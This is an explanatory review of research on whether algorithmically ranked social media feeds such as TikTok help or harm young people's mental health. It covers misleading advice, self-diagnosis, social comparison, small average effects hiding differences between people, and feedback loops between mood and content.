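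The most common reasons for looking were practical advice on coping (72 percent), reassurance (71 percent) and information about particular conditions (69 percent), and 65 percent wanted to connect with people who had been through the same thing. Sixty-six percent said that mental health posts had made them more aware of their own mental health, 49 percent had found support, and 40 percent had sought professional help after seeing such content. The report's summary gives 47 percent for seeking professional help, but that is the share who had looked for information about how to get help.

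The survey provides less evidence about ranking than its title suggests. Its definition of "social platforms" includes Reddit, Discord and even ChatGPT, although more than 70 percent of respondents named TikTok, YouTube or Instagram as their first choice. The interactions with other people that respondents described were usually in groups devoted to mental health, and their comments about algorithms were mostly complaints.

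All this evidence relies on users' own reports of benefit, which is a weakness. Milton's interviewees took part because they used these platforms for their mental health, so the interviews probably missed people who had tried that and found it useless. ReachOut's survey included people who had stopped using platforms this way, but they could have stopped because they recovered or because the platforms didn't help. ReachOut also has an interest in showing that young people want help online.

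How much the objection matters depends on the claim. People's own word is about the best evidence that they feel less alone. They can also reliably report whether they saw a doctor, though they might have gone anyway. A claim that feeds reduce symptoms needs measurements before and after, which neither the interviews nor the survey has. The same caution applies to people's reports that online posts led them to harm themselves.

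### Inaccurate advice and self-diagnosis

Information helps only if it is roughly right. In *Do you have depression?*, Turuba, Zenone and colleagues (2025) assessed the accuracy of mental health advice in the top 1,000 TikTok videos with the hashtag #mentalhealth. According to a summary by ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian project against misinformation, 33 percent of the videos that gave advice or information were misleading, and these had more views, likes, comments and shares on average than the accurate ones.

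Misleading videos can therefore make up more than a third of what people watch, even if they are only a third of the videos. If they had twice as many views on average as the others (an invented figure), they would account for about half of all viewing. However, a hashtag's most popular videos are not a sample of anyone's feed, and someone whose feed is full of licensed therapists may see far less bad advice.

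*Interpreting Multimodal Communication at Scale in Short-Form Video* (2026) reports that TikTok videos offering information drew more views than videos offering sympathy. The paper concludes that people use TikTok more as an informal health information service than as a support group. Views are an imperfect measure of what people wanted, because they also depend on which videos the recommender system showed. If the conclusion is right, though, it is even more important that the information in these videos is accurate.

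Survey results differ on how often viewers check mental health information. In ReachOut's survey, 58 percent said they fact-checked it before following it. Perea del Olmo and Coyle (2026), in *Navigating online mental health information ecosystems*, surveyed 106 people aged 18 to 28 in the UK and Ireland, nearly all of whom often came across mental health content without looking for it. Of these, 53.3 percent rarely or never verified what they came across that way. Both results could be true if people check the advice they mean to follow and ignore the rest. But people can still absorb claims they haven't checked. One participant in *Seeking in Cycles* said that information became "more solidified in my brain" with each repetition, and a ranked feed repeats whatever a person watches.

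Self-diagnosis is the most common worry. In Perea del Olmo and Coyle's survey, 76.4 percent of respondents had strongly suspected that they had a mental health condition. For some people, such a suspicion leads to proper care. One participant in *I See Me Here* took TikTok videos about ADHD to a psychiatrist, who had noticed the same behaviour and arranged a test that confirmed ADHD. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Amy Russell watched ADHD videos for two years before seeing a doctor. She said the diagnosis led to medication and improved her life, although she now can't get rid of the videos, which have become stranger and less trustworthy.

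Other participants in *I See Me Here* were wary of self-diagnosis. One had a friend who decided from TikTok videos that she had bipolar disorder, which ran in her family. The same participant had watched a popular video that presented enjoying the crunch of dry leaves as a sign of ADHD. One participant, a mental health practitioner, worried that an autism screening questionnaire had become so widely known that it might stop being useful.

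Some invented numbers show why videos like the one about leaves mislead. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 viewers have ADHD, and 45 of them recognise themselves in a video about losing track of time. If 40 percent of the other 950 viewers, or 380 people, also recognise themselves, only about one in ten of those who think "that's me" has the condition. Now suppose the recommender system targets the video well enough that 200 of the 1,000 viewers have ADHD. At the same rates, 180 people with ADHD and 320 without it would recognise themselves, and 36 percent of them would be right. Curation could therefore make self-diagnoses more accurate even if most were still wrong.

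In both successful cases, a clinician checked the suspicion. Perea del Olmo and Coyle's respondents named barriers to professional care among their reasons for diagnosing themselves, which complicates the case for feeds. People who can't get an assessment have the most to gain from information in a feed, but they have no clinician to correct them if that information is wrong.

### Support, comparison and the fear of judgement

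Yang, Hunhoff and colleagues, in *Social Media Activities With Different Content Characteristics and Adolescent Mental Health* (2025), tested the benefits of support more rigorously. They also measured social comparison and approval anxiety (nervousness about how others will react to one's posts), which might offset those benefits. They surveyed 2,105 Americans aged 12 to 18. To measure support, they asked, for instance, whether respondents could find emotional help on social media, or someone there to talk to about their problems.

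| | Link with depression | Link with anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Social support on social media | −0.06 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Approval anxiety | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Social comparison | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Each number is the difference in symptoms, in standard deviations, associated with a one standard deviation difference in the factor on the left, holding the other factors constant. More support was associated with slightly less depression, but this link was about a quarter as strong as the one between approval anxiety and depression. Without adjusting for the other factors, support was almost uncorrelated with depression (0.03). Teenagers who found more support on social media also tended to compare themselves with others more and worry more about approval.

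The researchers' figures for looking at other people's positive posts show how the three influences combine. Teenagers who saw more of these posts reported more support (0.09), more approval anxiety (0.11) and more comparison (0.19). Multiplying each of these by its link with depression, and adding the 0.07 that none of the three explains, gives the total:

$$0.07 + (0.09 \times -0.06) + (0.11 \times 0.25) + (0.19 \times 0.19) \approx 0.13$$

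Support takes about 0.005 off a total of 0.13.

This is the best evidence here that support on social media may do little for symptoms, but it does not establish whether that is true of curated feeds. It comes from a one-off survey, and unhappy teenagers may go looking for support. The positive posts were about good looks, achievements and fun, which is very different from a video about living with panic attacks. Yang and colleagues also measured only the support teenagers found on social media, and ask readers not to conclude that support is unimportant.

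The result does suggest that watching silently has one advantage, because people who seldom or never post have less reason to feel approval anxiety, the most harmful factor in the survey. Most of the TikTok users in *I See Me Here* did not usually post videos, although they did comment. Viewers can still compare themselves with other people, as a participant in the 2024 study did after seeing overly optimistic stories.

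### Videos sent to friends

Feeds can also help people maintain existing friendships. Schellewald's *Discussing the Role of TikTok Sharing Practices in Everyday Social Life* draws on ethnographic fieldwork with young adults in the UK and reports that they used the "For You" page as a source of things to share, both at a distance and in person. Sending a clip often meant little more than "thinking about you". Schellewald calls this phatic communication, meaning that its purpose is to keep in touch.

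In these exchanges the friend provides the support, and the recommender system keeps supplying reasons to get in touch. This may be especially helpful to someone who is too low to write a message. People can also use videos to express things that are hard to put into words. A participant in *Seeking in Cycles* valued videos that could show others what living with the illness was like, because many people did not understand the struggle.

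Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 TikTok users about how personalisation affected their understanding of themselves (*The Algorithmic Crystal*, 2022). Cullen, Lee and colleagues extend that idea from identity to communication (*Not Just 'For You'*, 2025). Milton's 2026 paper cites their work as evidence that curation can help people connect.

Sharing videos plausibly helps maintain friendships, but it is harder to show that it improves mental health. In Yang and colleagues' survey, teenagers who shared more of their private thoughts and feelings in messages to friends found more support but also compared themselves with others more. Overall, they had slightly more depression and anxiety. Swapping funny clips is lighter contact and might not have the same drawback, though the survey didn't cover it.

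### Relief now and help later

Whether a feed helps someone cope in the long run depends partly on the kind of coping it encourages. Problem-focused coping has the clearest route to lasting benefit. Viewers can soon find out whether a tip for getting the dishes done works, and learning the name of a symptom can make it easier to raise with a doctor. But people may gather information instead of using it. The participant who compared the feed to a slot machine thought that, without the compulsion to keep scrolling, they would probably have left and looked somewhere else. Search engines carry a similar risk. Another participant described looking up symptoms obsessively until the stress became self-reinforcing.

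Whether emotion-focused coping helps depends largely on what the comfort leads to. One of the TikTok users in *I See Me Here* found that videos put feelings into words, and then took those words to a therapist and a therapy group. But comfort can also keep people from getting better. A participant in the 2024 study described an online community whose members spiralled together, all needing help and none sure where to get it. Bickham, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Tied In on TikTok*, found that people discussing eating disorders on TikTok can form dense relationships, and that pairs who interacted more were more positive towards each other. That warmth might help someone recover, or it might make the illness harder to give up. In the audit *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), accounts that searched for help and engaged with the results still received suicide and self-harm material.

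Avoidant coping is common and the hardest kind to defend. Two-thirds of ReachOut's respondents used social platforms to distract themselves at stressful times. Some wanted calming clips, such as piano music, but a 19-year-old described "scrolling endlessly to avoid being alone with my thoughts". Chaudhary cites research finding that distraction helps less with mental health problems than tackling their source does. Schellewald (2024) found in a thesis that TikTok users turned to the app to withdraw from social pressure for a while, got carried away scrolling, and devised ways to stop.

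A short break can leave a person better able to face a problem, but distraction becomes a mistake when the break keeps getting longer, and an endless feed has no natural place to stop. How much a person loses by turning to the feed also depends on what other help is available. Someone on a waiting list for therapy loses little by watching kitten videos or learning a breathing exercise from a stranger in the meantime, but someone who could see a therapist next week may lose much more by putting it off because the feed brings enough relief.

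## The case that average effects are small and differ between people

Some researchers doubt that social media does much to the typical user's mental health, for better or worse. They include Patti Valkenburg, who studies media effects at the University of Amsterdam, and the psychologists Candice Odgers and Peter Etchells. Broadly, they hold that time on social media is only weakly linked to symptoms on average, that people respond to it differently, and that what people do there matters more than how long they spend there.

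City AM's *Let’s be honest, social media isn’t driving a teen mental health crisis* quotes Odgers's review of *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt's book blaming screens for a crisis in young people's mental health. Odgers wrote that research finds a "mix of no, small and mixed associations". In Laws's *One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens* (2026), Etchells distinguishes between kinds of use, saying that "not all social media time is the same".

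Most of the evidence for this view is about hours of social media use or users' own descriptions of what they do there, so it applies only indirectly to curated feeds.

### How weak the average link is

In *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, Cotton and Gleeson (2026) report that they analysed 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24 and were surprised to find "only a very weak link" between time on social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression. In *There is No Evidence that Social Media Use is Correlated*, Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues pooled 46 studies of young people and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

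A larger analysis from March 2026, by Teague and colleagues, seems to contradict them, but the disagreement is largely about how to describe a small association. The analysis pooled 153 studies that followed children over time, and higher social media use consistently went with more depression and thoughts of self-injury, according to Epocrates' *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (2026). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, Ferguson said screen time might predict "barely 1% or less" of mental health outcomes. Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist, said the same analysis could not prove cause but strengthened claims of possible harm.

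One percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. If researchers split teenagers into equal groups of heavier and lighter users, about 53 percent of the heavier users would have above-average symptoms, compared with 47 percent of the lighter users. The time a teenager spends online would therefore be a very weak guide to how that teenager is doing.

A small percentage of variation can still matter. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials, with 1,491 participants, in which some people cut down on social media or gave it up for a while. Doing so reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations. That accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in symptoms, but it means the average person who cut down had fewer symptoms than about 60 percent of those who did not.

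These trials are better evidence of cause than surveys, although participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better. The trials also removed messages from friends along with the ranked feed, so they can't show which of the two mattered. Finding out would require experiments that change only the ranking.

Long-term studies have produced conflicting results. In Sweden, time on social media had no link with symptoms five years later (Karolinska Institutet's *Social media use during adolescence not linked to later mental ill-health* (2026)). In London, children who used social media for more than three hours a day at age 11 or 12 were more likely to have symptoms at 13 to 15, as O'Hare reports in *Children’s extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety*. Sample size may explain part of the difference. The Swedish researchers sent questionnaires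 to 500 people, while the London study had data on more than 2,300. Even if all 500 had replied, a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.1 about four times in ten.

### How an average of zero can hide a fifth of users

An average also says nothing about how much people differ. Suppose that a feed worsens symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations in 10 percent of users, improves them by 0.3 in another 10 percent, and leaves the other 80 percent unaffected. The average effect is:

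$$(0.10 \times 0.3) + (0.10 \times -0.3) + (0.80 \times 0) = 0$$

If algorithmic curation left 100 of every 1,000 users worse off and 100 better off by the same amount, an experiment that compared only averages would show no average effect, however many people took part.

Researchers could instead test whether scores are more spread out among people who use the feed. With these numbers, the standard deviation would be less than 1 percent larger, assuming the effects are unrelated to people's original symptoms. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 100,000 people in each group. If researchers knew in advance who belonged to the harmed tenth, they could detect the harm with about 175 of those people in each group.

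Nobody yet knows how to identify those people, so Valkenburg's group measured each person many times. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) followed 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 at a Dutch school for a week. The pupils answered questions on their phones six times a day about how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour.

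On average, the pupils were no happier or unhappier after passive use, which means reading or watching without contacting anyone. But the correlation between passive use and happiness ranged from −0.24 in one pupil to 0.68 in another. Beyens and colleagues counted correlations between −0.10 and 0.10 as no effect, and by that standard 46 percent of pupils felt better after passive use and 10 percent felt worse. They suggest that earlier studies found small effects by averaging over people who respond differently.

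These percentages say little about ranked feeds. Passive use included reading WhatsApp messages, and the researchers did not ask about TikTok.

The percentages are also uncertain. Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025), in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, reanalysed the data and found that only one of the 63 pupils had an association clearly larger than negligible. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive, which does not mean there was no effect. Each pupil had answered only about 34 times.

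Their other statistical objection is that the model used by Beyens and colleagues pulls each person's uncertain result towards the group average. Counting those results therefore makes people look more alike than they are. Vuorre and colleagues used the model's estimate of the whole population instead. Passive use went with an average rise of 0.17 points on the seven-point happiness scale, and the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.42. If effects follow a bell curve and a change of less than 0.14 points is too small to notice, the share of people who feel worse is:

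$$P(\text{effect} < -0.14) = \Phi\left(\frac{-0.14 - 0.17}{0.42}\right) \approx 0.23$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The estimate of 23 percent is more than twice the original 10 percent, but the plausible range is 8 to 39 percent. The same method gives an estimate of 53 percent for the share who feel better, with a range of 36 to 69 percent. So people probably do differ, but one week of data from 63 pupils is too little to tell how many are harmed.

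### What later studies found

Differences in how sensitive adolescents are to social media may not last. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, followed 297 Dutch adolescents for three weeks in late 2019 and three more in June 2020. Those who were happier than others in the first period were usually happier in the second too (a correlation of 0.73), but the link between an adolescent's social media use and happiness in the first period hardly predicted that link in the second (0.11).

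Social media had a negative effect on well-being both times for only 3 percent of the adolescents. The published averages and spreads imply that roughly 28 percent had a negative effect the first time and 12 percent the second, so chance alone would put 3 or 4 percent in both groups. Effects on self-esteem were somewhat more consistent, with 9 percent of the adolescents experiencing a negative effect both times.

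The instability may be partly real, since a COVID-19 lockdown fell between the two periods. It may also come from measurement error or a change in how the researchers asked about use. Either way, parents and clinicians can't yet use a few weeks of data to predict which teenagers social media will harm.

The Amsterdam group's newer results are less reassuring. For *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2025), Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues had 479 adolescents aged 14 to 18 fill in a diary every evening for 100 days in 2023. On days when they used social media more, 64 percent tended to be less happy, 11 percent tended to be happier, and 24 percent showed no real difference.

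| Platform | Average link with happiness that day | Average link with closeness to friends |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| WhatsApp | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.17 |

The three apps with negative links rely heavily on recommended posts, while people use the other two mostly for messages. This pattern is consistent with ranked feeds being the problem, although van der Wal and colleagues also mention idealised images and time taken from other activities as possible reasons.

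The two studies used different methods, so the rise from 10 to 64 percent does not mean that social media became six times as harmful. Van der Wal and colleagues counted any link stronger than 0.05 as an effect, whereas the threshold in the 2020 study was 0.10. They also asked about the whole day instead of the past hour, and included TikTok.

The average link across all platforms was still weak, at −0.08. Judging by how much the answers varied, an extra hour and a half of use went with a fall of about one point on the 100-point happiness scale. Someone could count as negatively affected after a fall of less than one point. The researchers also did not record what else happened each day, and a teenager who is ill at home may both scroll more and feel worse because of the illness.

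If the diary results reflect effects of social media, most of these teenagers would be slightly worse off. That would support the claim that the average effect is small, but not the idea that large harms and benefits cancel out.

A study that could detect cancelling effects would need to do several things.

- It would have to measure benefits as well as harms, and report the uncertainty in how much people differ.
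- It would need far more data on each person. With 92 diary entries, the average in the 100-day study, one person's correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. Reducing that to 0.05 would take roughly 1,500 entries.
- It should assign each person periods of heavier and lighter use by chance, so that a bad day can't explain both the scrolling and the mood.
- It should test the same people again months later.

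An approach that needs fewer resources is to predict who will be harmed, for example people with a history of eating disorders, and recruit enough of them to test the prediction. Vuorre and colleagues favour this kind of research, which looks for characteristics that explain why effects differ between people.

### Comparing oneself with others

A Norwegian study by Brunborg and colleagues, published in October 2026, provides the clearest recent evidence that the kind of use matters. Laws reports that more than 4,000 adolescents with a mean age of 14 answered questions about five things people do or experience on social media: comparing themselves with others, passing the time, seeking support, receiving hostility and being hostile. They also answered questions by phone about symptoms of five mental health conditions.

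Social comparison accounted for 20 to 26 percent of the variance in symptoms of generalised anxiety, social anxiety and major depression, and 6 to 9 percent for ADHD and oppositional defiant disorder (a pattern of angry, defiant behaviour). Hostility from others accounted for 3 to 6 percent across the five conditions, and passing the time had no independent link with any of them.

Other research finds stronger links when it measures more than hours of use. *Correlations between social media addiction and anxiety, depression, FoMO, loneliness and self-esteem* pools 32 one-off surveys of students, and *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders* pools 24 studies of risk factors in how young people use social media. The table's last column shows the percentage of people in the higher-scoring half on each measure who would have above-average symptoms. If there were no link, it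 would be 50 percent.

| What researchers measured | Correlation with symptoms | Variance accounted for | Above-average symptoms in the higher half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen time (Ferguson's estimate) | up to 0.10 | up to 1% | up to 53% |
| Various risk factors | 0.21 | 5% | 57% |
| Addictive use | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Social comparison (Norway) | about 0.45 to 0.51 | 20 to 26% | 65 to 67% |

The figure for risk factors is an average of very different results. The studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.45.

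Some of the strength of these links may come from the wording of addiction questionnaires, which typically ask whether people use social media to forget their problems or become restless without it. Anxious or depressed people are more likely to say yes, regardless of how social media affects them.

Variance measures how much people's scores differ. If comparison accounts for 25 percent of the variance in depression scores, knowing how much teenagers compare themselves with others improves predictions of those scores by that proportion. It does not mean that comparison causes a quarter of depression, or that depression would fall by a quarter if comparison stopped.

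The prediction works equally well in the other direction, because depression scores would account for the same 25 percent of the variance in comparison. Depressed teenagers may judge themselves more harshly and so compare themselves with others more. A third factor, such as bullying at school, could cause both. The percentage also depends on how much people differ. If every teenager compared themselves with others to the same degree, comparison would account for none of the variance in depression, even if it made them all more depressed.

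The result for passing the time requires similarly careful interpretation. Suppose scrolling for longer leads teenagers to compare themselves more with others, which makes them anxious. If researchers hold comparison constant, scrolling will seem harmless even though it indirectly caused the anxiety.

### What hours of use leave out

Critics of this view object that time on a platform does not measure what the feed showed. Griffiths and colleagues found that people with and without eating disorders spent similar amounts of time on TikTok but received very different videos, a difference that a study counting only minutes would have missed.

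One reply is that the measurements of time spent on social media are sound. *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity* reports that people's own estimates of their use predict well-being about as well as logged data. This answers a complaint about the accuracy of the measurements, but neither the estimates nor the logs record which posts people saw.

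Etchells's better reply is to agree, and he welcomes research that goes beyond time spent and looks at how people use social media. But the Norwegian survey relied on adolescents' descriptions of their own behaviour, and a girl who constantly compares her body with others' may have a feed that keeps showing her other people's bodies. To separate her habits from the feed's influence, researchers would need a record of what it showed her.

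In *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small?*, the psychologist Twenge objects that an influential 2019 paper reached its small estimate by grouping social media with television and even owning a computer. She cites another study in which girls who used social media for at least five hours a day had three times the risk of depression.

Heavy social media use can go with a tripled risk of depression and still correlate only weakly with it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 girls, 50 are very heavy users. If 15 of those 50 are depressed, along with 95 of the other 950, heavy users have three times the rate of depression (30 percent against 10), yet heavy use accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance in who is depressed. That share is small mostly because there are so few heavy users. Neither figure shows that heavy use caused the depression, and Odgers argues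 that young people who already have mental health problems use these platforms "more often or in different ways", as quoted in After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*.

Some evidence supports Odgers's description. Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues (2025), in *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions*, analysed data on 3,340 people aged 11 to 19 in the UK, including diagnostic assessments by clinical raters. Those with a mental health condition spent more time on social media and were less happy with how many online friends they had. These findings fit her argument, but they are also consistent with social media having contributed to the illness.

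A small average effect can also hide severe harm to a few people. If a feed worsened symptoms by one standard deviation in one user out of 100 and did nothing to the rest, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, too small for almost any study to detect. Research on the general population is especially likely to overlook people who are already ill, and National Elf Service's *Critical lack of evidence about social media use and youth mental health* points out that evidence about them is scarce.

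Researchers who emphasise small averages can accept this but reply that a hidden group of badly harmed users is only a possibility until someone finds it. The same average could also hide a few people who benefit greatly. These researchers can also argue that the average matters for measures that apply to everyone, such as Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025. Cotton and Gleeson think that restricting access alone may miss the broader picture. In Nowak's *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?* (2026), the Stanford psychologist Jeff Hancock describes what teenagers feel they are losing, including contact with teammates and grandparents.

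In the example of cancelling effects, a ban would help 100 of 1,000 users and take something useful from another 100. The two groups count equally in an average, but few people would accept one teenager's relapse into anorexia in exchange for a slightly better mood for several others. Whether a small average effect is reassuring therefore depends on how serious the harms are, as well as how many people they affect.

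## Does distress shape the feed, or the feed the distress?

Young people with mental health problems may use these platforms differently, as Odgers argues, and the platforms may also make those problems worse. To test for effects in both directions, researchers need to observe which change comes first or, better, cause one of the changes themselves.

### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers often analyse panel studies with a cross-lagged model, which uses people's symptoms and social media use in one survey round to predict both in the next. If earlier use improves the prediction of later symptoms, use may be affecting symptoms, and if earlier symptoms improve the prediction of later use, symptoms may be affecting use. Both can happen at once.

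The original version of the model does not separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. Suppose one girl has an unhappy home, is always on her phone and is usually miserable, while a classmate with a happier home is neither. The first girl's symptom score varies a little each time, so her last score is an imperfect measure of her usual state, and her phone use adds information about it. Phone use may then predict later symptoms in the model, although neither girl's use has ever changed.

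A newer version, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, deals with this problem. Chen and Xu (2026), in *Reciprocal relationship between boredom proneness and problematic social media use*, used it on four rounds of data from 2,163 Chinese adolescents. It splits each score into the average for everyone in that round, the person's lasting distance from the average, and whatever is left over. Only the leftovers enter the predictions:

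$$S_{t+1} = a\,S_t + b\,U_t + \text{noise}$$

$$U_{t+1} = c\,U_t + d\,S_t + \text{noise}$$

*S* is how far a person's symptoms are from their own usual level, and *U* is the same for social media use. *a* and *c* measure how much of a deviation carries over to the next round. The cross-lagged effects are *b* and *d*. If *b* is positive, people who use social media more than they usually do tend to have worse symptoms than usual in the next round. The two girls would no longer distort the result, because their use never departs from its usual level.

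Comparing people with themselves over time controls for outside causes that stay the same, such as a lasting family problem, as long as their effects stay the same too. It does not control for causes that come and go. If a boy's classmates start bullying him in the autumn, he might retreat to his phone that winter and be depressed by the following year. Researchers using this model would then attribute to his phone use some of the depression that the bullying caused.

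When questionnaires are a year apart, a days-long feedback loop between distress and the feed will appear mostly as a correlation between symptoms and social media use in the same round, which doesn't show which affects the other.

### Compulsive use and depression

Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes an attempt to separate the two directions of influence. In a study published in *Pediatrics*, Jason Nagata of the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues analysed five yearly rounds of data on 11,279 American adolescents, who were 12 on average at the start. In the middle teenage years, rises in compulsive social media use tended to predict later rises in depressive symptoms, and vice versa. The pattern was clearest among girls. The researchers found no such cycle for anxiety.

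Adolescents with at least one social media account rated six signs of addiction from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very often"). The signs were preoccupation, needing more and more time online, using social media to lift a bad mood, restlessness without it, conflict with school or family, and failing to cut back. Average scores stayed between 1.86 and 2.10, so most participants were far from addicted. Parents or caregivers reported the symptoms.

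Having a parent and a teenager each fill in one questionnaire is an advantage, because a gloomy teenager who filled in both might give gloomy answers to each. But parents may notice a withdrawn child more readily than a worried one, which would make a cycle involving anxiety harder to detect.

The study measured compulsive use but did not record what anyone's feed contained. Teenagers can check their phones compulsively because of recommended videos, a group chat or the number of likes on a photo. The result supports the idea that depression and compulsive use affect each other, but how much ranking contributes to compulsive use is still a guess.

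Panel studies that measured use in other ways found different patterns. Nagata's team had earlier analyzed how much time the same children spent on social media from age 9 or 10 to age 12 or 13. UCSF's *Yes, Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025) reports that increases in use predicted more depressive symptoms later, but increases in symptoms did not predict more use. The coefficients were small, at 0.07 and 0.09 for the last two yearly intervals. Children who used social media more than others did not have more symptoms overall. Nine-year-olds have little say over how long they spend on a phone, which may be why symptoms did not lead to more use at that age.

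Steinsbekk, Nesi and Wichstrøm followed young people from age 10 to 16 and counted how often they liked, commented and posted. According to PsyPost's *Study finds no link between social media activity and changes in depression*, they found no effect in either direction. Cheng and Humphrey (2026), in *New large study finds little evidence*, also draw on their own research to question whether TikTok and video games are causing teenagers' rising anxiety and depression. By contrast, Remondi, La Tona and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms*, again measured compulsive use and found effects in both directions, a relationship their abstract calls a "dynamic feedback loop".

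Both studies that found a two-way pattern measured loss of control. Loss of control may itself cause the harm, or these questionnaires, like others about addiction, may partly measure distress. More panel studies of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because they would use the same questionnaires.

Economists can also isolate the effect of use on distress by finding something that changes people's use but that their distress could not have caused. The working paper *Flick, Click, and Sick* uses the September 2016 launch of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. People who already had good local 4G coverage and used mobile internet could take up the app more easily. The paper estimates that exposure to short-video platforms worsened mental health by 80 percent as much as unemployment does. That is a very large effect, and the estimate depends on the assumption that well-connected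 people did not also change in other ways after 2016, for example by playing more mobile games. It also includes the effect of the whole app, not only its feed, and of the time the app took from other activities.

### A loop without a recommender system

Better evidence that mood and content affect each other comes from ordinary web browsing. *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) reports four studies with 1,145 participants. In the first two, 734 people browsed freely and shared their history, and the researchers scored each page by counting its positive and negative words. People who read more negative pages had slightly more symptoms, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14, or less than 2 percent of the variation. Those who started in a worse mood chose more negative pages, and those who read more negative pages felt worse afterwards, even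 allowing for their mood at the start.

In the third study, Kelly and Sharot randomly assigned 55 people to read two very negative pages and 47 to read two neutral ones, all taken from pages that people in the first study had visited. The negative pages lowered mood. The type of page explained about 15 percent of the variation in later mood that remained after accounting for earlier mood, age and gender.

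Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. The people who had read the negative pages chose pages about 30 percent more negative than those the others chose, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Kelly and Sharot conclude that the causal relationship runs both ways.

The experiment provides stronger evidence that content affects mood than that mood affects what people choose to read. The researchers changed mood only through the pages they randomly assigned, so the subject of those pages could also explain what people read next. Someone who has just read about a murder might look up the trial out of curiosity. A cleaner test would lower people's mood with something unrelated, such as sad music, and then record what they read. The assigned pages were also extreme, at least 2.5 standard deviations more negative than the average page in the first study.

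Still, the results show that a loop can form without a recommender system, since people who choose their own reading can keep themselves in a low mood. Kelly and Sharot suggest that algorithms trained on past behaviour could strengthen the loop by promoting similar content, but they did not test this. Their analysis covered text but not images or videos, and could not include social media pages behind a password.

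Kelly and Sharot also tested a way to weaken the loop. When 55 people saw labels on search results predicting whether each page would make them "feel better" or "feel worse", they chose fewer negative pages than 54 people without labels. In a follow-up, all 200 participants saw labels, and they felt better after choosing pages with more positive labels. It is hard to tell how much the labels themselves improved mood, because the follow-up had no unlabelled group. Kelly and Sharot also warn against choosing information only by how it makes people feel, since an unpleasant page about smoking and cancer could save a reader's life.

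Short videos seem to have similar effects on how people feel. *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content* reports that participants' sentiment scores fell after a week of negative videos and rose after a week of positive ones.

Unhappy people may not always choose gloomier material. In *College Student Depressive Symptoms Linked to Feeling Worse During Social Media Use*, Tuck, Jackson and Thompson found that students with more depressive symptoms used social media in more emotionally negative ways. But in *How to Hack Media Choices to Improve Mental Health*, Russell (2026) describes research at the University of California, Davis, in which depressed or anxious students tended to choose media that might improve their mood, while lonely students tended to choose media likely to make them feel worse. Distress may therefore start a harmful loop in some people and a helpful one in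 others, depending on how they respond to it.

### What the feed showed, and how it seemed

Carole Leung, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Dallas, and her colleagues studied how 60 young adults responded to personalised feeds. Epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026) summarises the study, which was published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each participant watched videos recommended by their own TikTok or Instagram account, and popular videos from new accounts with no viewing history. While they watched, the researchers recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG) and compared the left and right frontal regions. Relatively greater activity on the right is associated with more negative emotion.

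About a fifth of the recommended videos were about friendships or romantic partners. Participants with more depressive symptoms saw fewer positive videos of these and more negative and neutral ones, after the researchers accounted for sex and total screen time. Their brain activity also leaned more towards the negative pattern while they watched their own feeds, but not while they watched the popular videos.

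The difference between the two sets of videos makes it less likely that people with more symptoms react badly to everything, but it doesn't explain how their feeds came to differ. A lonely student may skip videos of happy couples because they hurt to watch, and the recommender system may then show fewer of them. Or a feed with few friendly, affectionate scenes may make the student gloomier. A break-up might also lead someone both to watch sad videos and to feel depressed.

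On average, participants did not respond more negatively to personalised feeds than to the popular videos, and they liked the personalised feeds better. With only 60 people, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.35 or more, so it would probably have missed weaker links and may have overestimated any it did find. The participants were psychology students, mostly women. Leung's team is now collecting data on teenagers aged 13 to 16 for a possible long-term study.

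The feed may also affect people through their beliefs about it. *Study explores link between social media algorithms and loneliness* (Dolan, 2024) describes two studies in which Samuel Hardman Taylor and Mina Choi asked Instagram users how insensitive its algorithms seemed and how "responsive" they seemed, meaning how well they appeared to understand and support the user.

The first study was a one-off survey of 468 users aged 19 to 68. People who found the algorithms insensitive were lonelier at every age. Younger adults who found them responsive were less lonely, while older adults who found them responsive were lonelier, perhaps because they used Instagram instead of seeing people.

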